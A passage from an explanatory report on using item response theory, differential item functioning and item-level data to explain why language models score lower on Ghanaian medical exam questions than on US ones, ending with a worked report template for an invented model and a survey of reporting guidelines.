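where θ (theta) is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%.

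Suppose one model gets 80% on questions with a difficulty of −1, and another gets 60% on questions with a difficulty of 1. Rearranging the formula gives θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P)), so their abilities are:

> First model: −1 + ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 0.39
>
> Second model: 1 + ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 1.41

The second model has the lower score but the higher ability. The first would get only about 35% of the harder questions right.

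In practice, nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a program starts with rough values and adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until they fit the recorded answers as well as possible. Putting two tests on one scale requires that some test takers take both or that the tests share some questions.

This method can't explain a regional gap if only models take the tests. If every model does worse on the Ghanaian questions, the program will estimate that those questions are harder, whether they are hard for everyone or the models all lack local knowledge. Telling these two explanations apart requires test takers who have the local knowledge, such as Ghanaian doctors.

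A builder might also use the estimates to choose questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a question is most informative about a model when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. In the Rasch model, a question's information is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when P is 50% and less than 0.05 when P is 95%. But dropping the easy questions would lower every score and change the planned mix of specialties. That may be fine for ranking models, but the score would no longer support the school's claim about the questions senior doctors ask.

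### What MedIRT adds to accuracy

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, applied item response theory to 80 language models. Their framework, MedIRT, used 1,100 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA, with 100 on each of 11 topics. They also estimated each question's discrimination, a, which measures how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones:

> P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

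Ranking the models by ability gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, so estimating ability made little difference for choosing a model from a ranking. The top five, led by GPT-5, held the same places in both rankings, and the next ten moved by at most two places.

The topic results varied more. Claude 3 Opus ranked 23rd overall but first in communication and social science. The reliability figures imply that a typical ability estimate is uncertain by about half a standard deviation either way, so a surprising first place in one of 11 topics could be partly luck. Luo and colleagues conclude that communication is hard for all the models, even after adjusting for question difficulty. But they analysed each topic separately, with the average ability set to 0 each time, so the ability scores can't show that models are weaker in one topic than in another.

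MedIRT was more useful for finding bad questions. On 15 of the 1,100 questions, stronger models were more likely to be wrong than weaker ones. One was about rapid prototyping and had "all of the above" as the intended answer, but the other options were too imprecise for that to be clearly right. The method misses other errors, though. If no model chooses the keyed answer, the program can't estimate the question's difficulty, and Luo and colleagues left such questions out of their summary of question statistics. Wrong keys are probably more common among these questions, so a builder should also use the convergence check.

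Some of the difficulty estimates also look unreliable. The median estimate is about −0.5 but the mean is 9.5, so a few must be extremely high. Eighty models are probably too few to estimate two values for every question precisely.

### Finding questions that are unexpectedly hard for models

Differential item functioning means that two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) explains. Checking for it between models and local doctors on a regional test could find questions that are harder for models than their overall ability predicts.

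Suppose some models and doctors do equally well on general medicine. On a question about the first malaria drug to give in Ghana, 85% of the doctors are right but only 55% of the models. On the Rasch scale, the question is harder for the models by

> ln(0.85 / 0.15) − ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 1.5 units

The comparison depends on anchor questions, which are equally hard for both groups and put the groups' abilities on the same scale. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used anchors to compare translated questions. Their anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. They then tested whether each of the other questions became harder or easier in translation.

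For a regional test, having clinicians choose the anchor questions before anyone sees the results would be safer. If models are somewhat weak on nearly all the Ghanaian questions, results on even the most stable ones will reflect some of that weakness, and the comparison will hide it. Questions with the same answer in every country make better anchors.

Testing thousands of questions also produces false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate per question, AfriMed-QA's 3,910 expert questions would produce about 195 flags by chance. Dhar and colleagues used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged questions to 5%.

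Translating a regional test can change which questions are hardest for AI models. One study ran 102 models on maths questions in 11 languages and 103 models on general-knowledge questions in seven, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. It compared the questions' difficulty rankings across languages on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was 0.54 for maths. In the general-knowledge set, it was 0.65 for science and medicine and 0.56 for other subjects. Medical questions therefore seem to translate somewhat better than most, but the builder should still check each one in the new language.

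A model's single right or wrong answer is too little to judge a question by, but its answers to a group of questions can be informative. Suppose 160 of the Ghanaian questions have local answers. The Rasch model predicts that Model A will get 130 of them right, based on their difficulty for Ghanaian doctors and Model A's ability on the anchors, but Model A gets only 118. The margin of error is about 10 questions, so the shortfall of 12 is probably not just bad luck.

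A flagged question may still be a good one. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) analysed 42,180 questions from American school tests and found that many of the words linked to flagged questions came from minor topics that the test plan included on purpose. On a regional test, those topics may be what the builder wants to measure. Local clinicians should check the answer key and wording of each flagged question, and keep the question if both are sound.

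### What is lost when only totals are published

These analyses need every model's answer to every question, which builders often don't publish. Even a simple comparison of two models is less precise without them. Suppose Model A gets 84% of the 800 Ghanaian questions right and Model B gets 81%. From the totals alone, the difference is 3.0 ± 3.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the individual answers show that only A was right on 52 questions and only B on 28, the difference is 3.0 ± 2.2 points, which is clearly above zero.

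Total scores can also hide that a test measures the wrong thing. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from a test of simple deduction, in which models had to work out which animal another animal was afraid of. The questions fell into three groups based on which models got them right. The correct answer was mostly sheep in one group, wolf in another, and mouse or cat in the third. The scores therefore depended partly on which animals a model tended to name. Questions in a medical test might similarly group by who wrote them, and a total score would not show this.

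Stanford's public catalogue has 114,839 individual responses from 31 models or model versions to the questions in AfriMed-QA, which Olatunji and colleagues collected. The catalogue also reports a Rasch analysis that used 80% of the responses to predict the rest. Given one right and one wrong response, it rated the right one as more likely to be correct 87% of the time. Most models therefore tend to do worse on the same questions. This doesn't show why those questions are hard, because the data include no doctors' answers. Giving a few hundred of the questions to doctors in Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya would make the existing responses much more useful.

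A builder can publish results for each question without exposing the private text by releasing only the question's number, specialty and country, and whether each model got it right. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also suggests giving the full data only to verified researchers, or publishing it after a fixed delay.

### A completed report

This report for the invented Model A uses the Ghanaian test and its control set. The margins of error for both sets allow for a correlation of 0.02 between questions from the same writer.

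| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Model A, version of 12 October 2026; tested on 3 November 2026 with web search off and medium reasoning |
| Question sets | MedQA test split (1,273); Ghanaian set (800, from 100 writers); new US set (800, from 100 writers) |
| Scoring | Accepts the option's letter or exact text; no more than 3 unreadable answers on any set |
| MedQA score | 94.0% ± 1.3 |
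| Ghanaian score | 84.0% ± 2.7 |
| Raw gap | 10.0 ± 3.0 points |
| Chance-corrected gap | 13.4 points |
| Gap after reweighting to the Ghanaian specialty mix | 8.6 ± 3.3 points |
| Control-set gap (MedQA minus new US set) | 4.0 ± 2.6 points |
| New US set minus Ghanaian set | 6.0 ± 3.5 points |
| Wrong keys, estimated from expert review | Ghanaian set 2.4%; new US set 1.0% |
| Contamination | MedQA: up to 1.5 points by the reconstruction test; Ghanaian set: 84.4% on public questions, 83.3% on private ones |
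| Human baseline | Ghanaian doctors: 82% on the Ghanaian set, 76% on the new US set; US doctors: 77% and 84% |
| Local questions | 118 of 160 right (74%), against 554 of 640 others (87%) |
| What the result supports | Model A is less accurate on new Ghanaian exam questions than on new US ones, and general difficulty is unlikely to be the reason. |
| What it does not support | The scores don't show whether Model A would help or harm patients in a Ghanaian hospital. |

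Model A's two main scores differ by 10 points, but it also loses 4 points on new US questions. That leaves 6 points between the new US set and the Ghanaian set. The difference in answer-key errors explains about 1 of these points, and lower accuracy on local questions explains about 2.5. The remaining 2 or 3 points are within the margin of error. Someone who saw only the two main scores might have attributed all 10 points to missing knowledge of Ghanaian medicine.

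The difference in scores between the public and private questions is 1.1 ± 5.3 points, so a moderate contamination effect could have gone unnoticed.

The reasoning setting belongs in the report because scores depend on it. Warner and colleagues found that allowing a model more reasoning raised its scores almost steadily. Comparing one model on a high setting with another on a low one could therefore be misleading.

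### Existing reporting guidelines

Several guidelines already cover medical AI studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, compares six of them. TRIPOD-LLM is the closest to this template and has 19 main items and 50 sub-items for many kinds of language-model study. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, CONSORT-AI clinical trials, and SPIRIT-AI trial protocols. CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice, and *Risk-centered benchmarking of large language models for AI-enabled counseling* follows it.

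For exam studies, *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations* used a 12-item checklist covering the dataset, testing setup and evaluation methods. The review found that studies differed so much in their prompts, model versions and reporting of pass marks that their results were hard to compare.

Older guidelines for medical AI leave out some of what a language-model study needs to report. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out that a language model can give different answers to the same question, and that its training data may overlap with the test. The TRIPOD-LLM guideline is designed for these models, but researchers don't always report the items it lists. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied it to published studies of kidney medicine and found that many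 left out details of their data and prompts, and few shared their code.

None of these guidelines is designed mainly to explain why a model scores differently on two exams. The template therefore differs from them most in its entries for the control-set gap, the comparison of wrong answer keys and the scores of doctors from both countries. It covers other matters in much less detail, such as how the researchers chose their prompt or whether they shared their code. A builder should complete TRIPOD-LLM for the whole study and add this table to report the gap.
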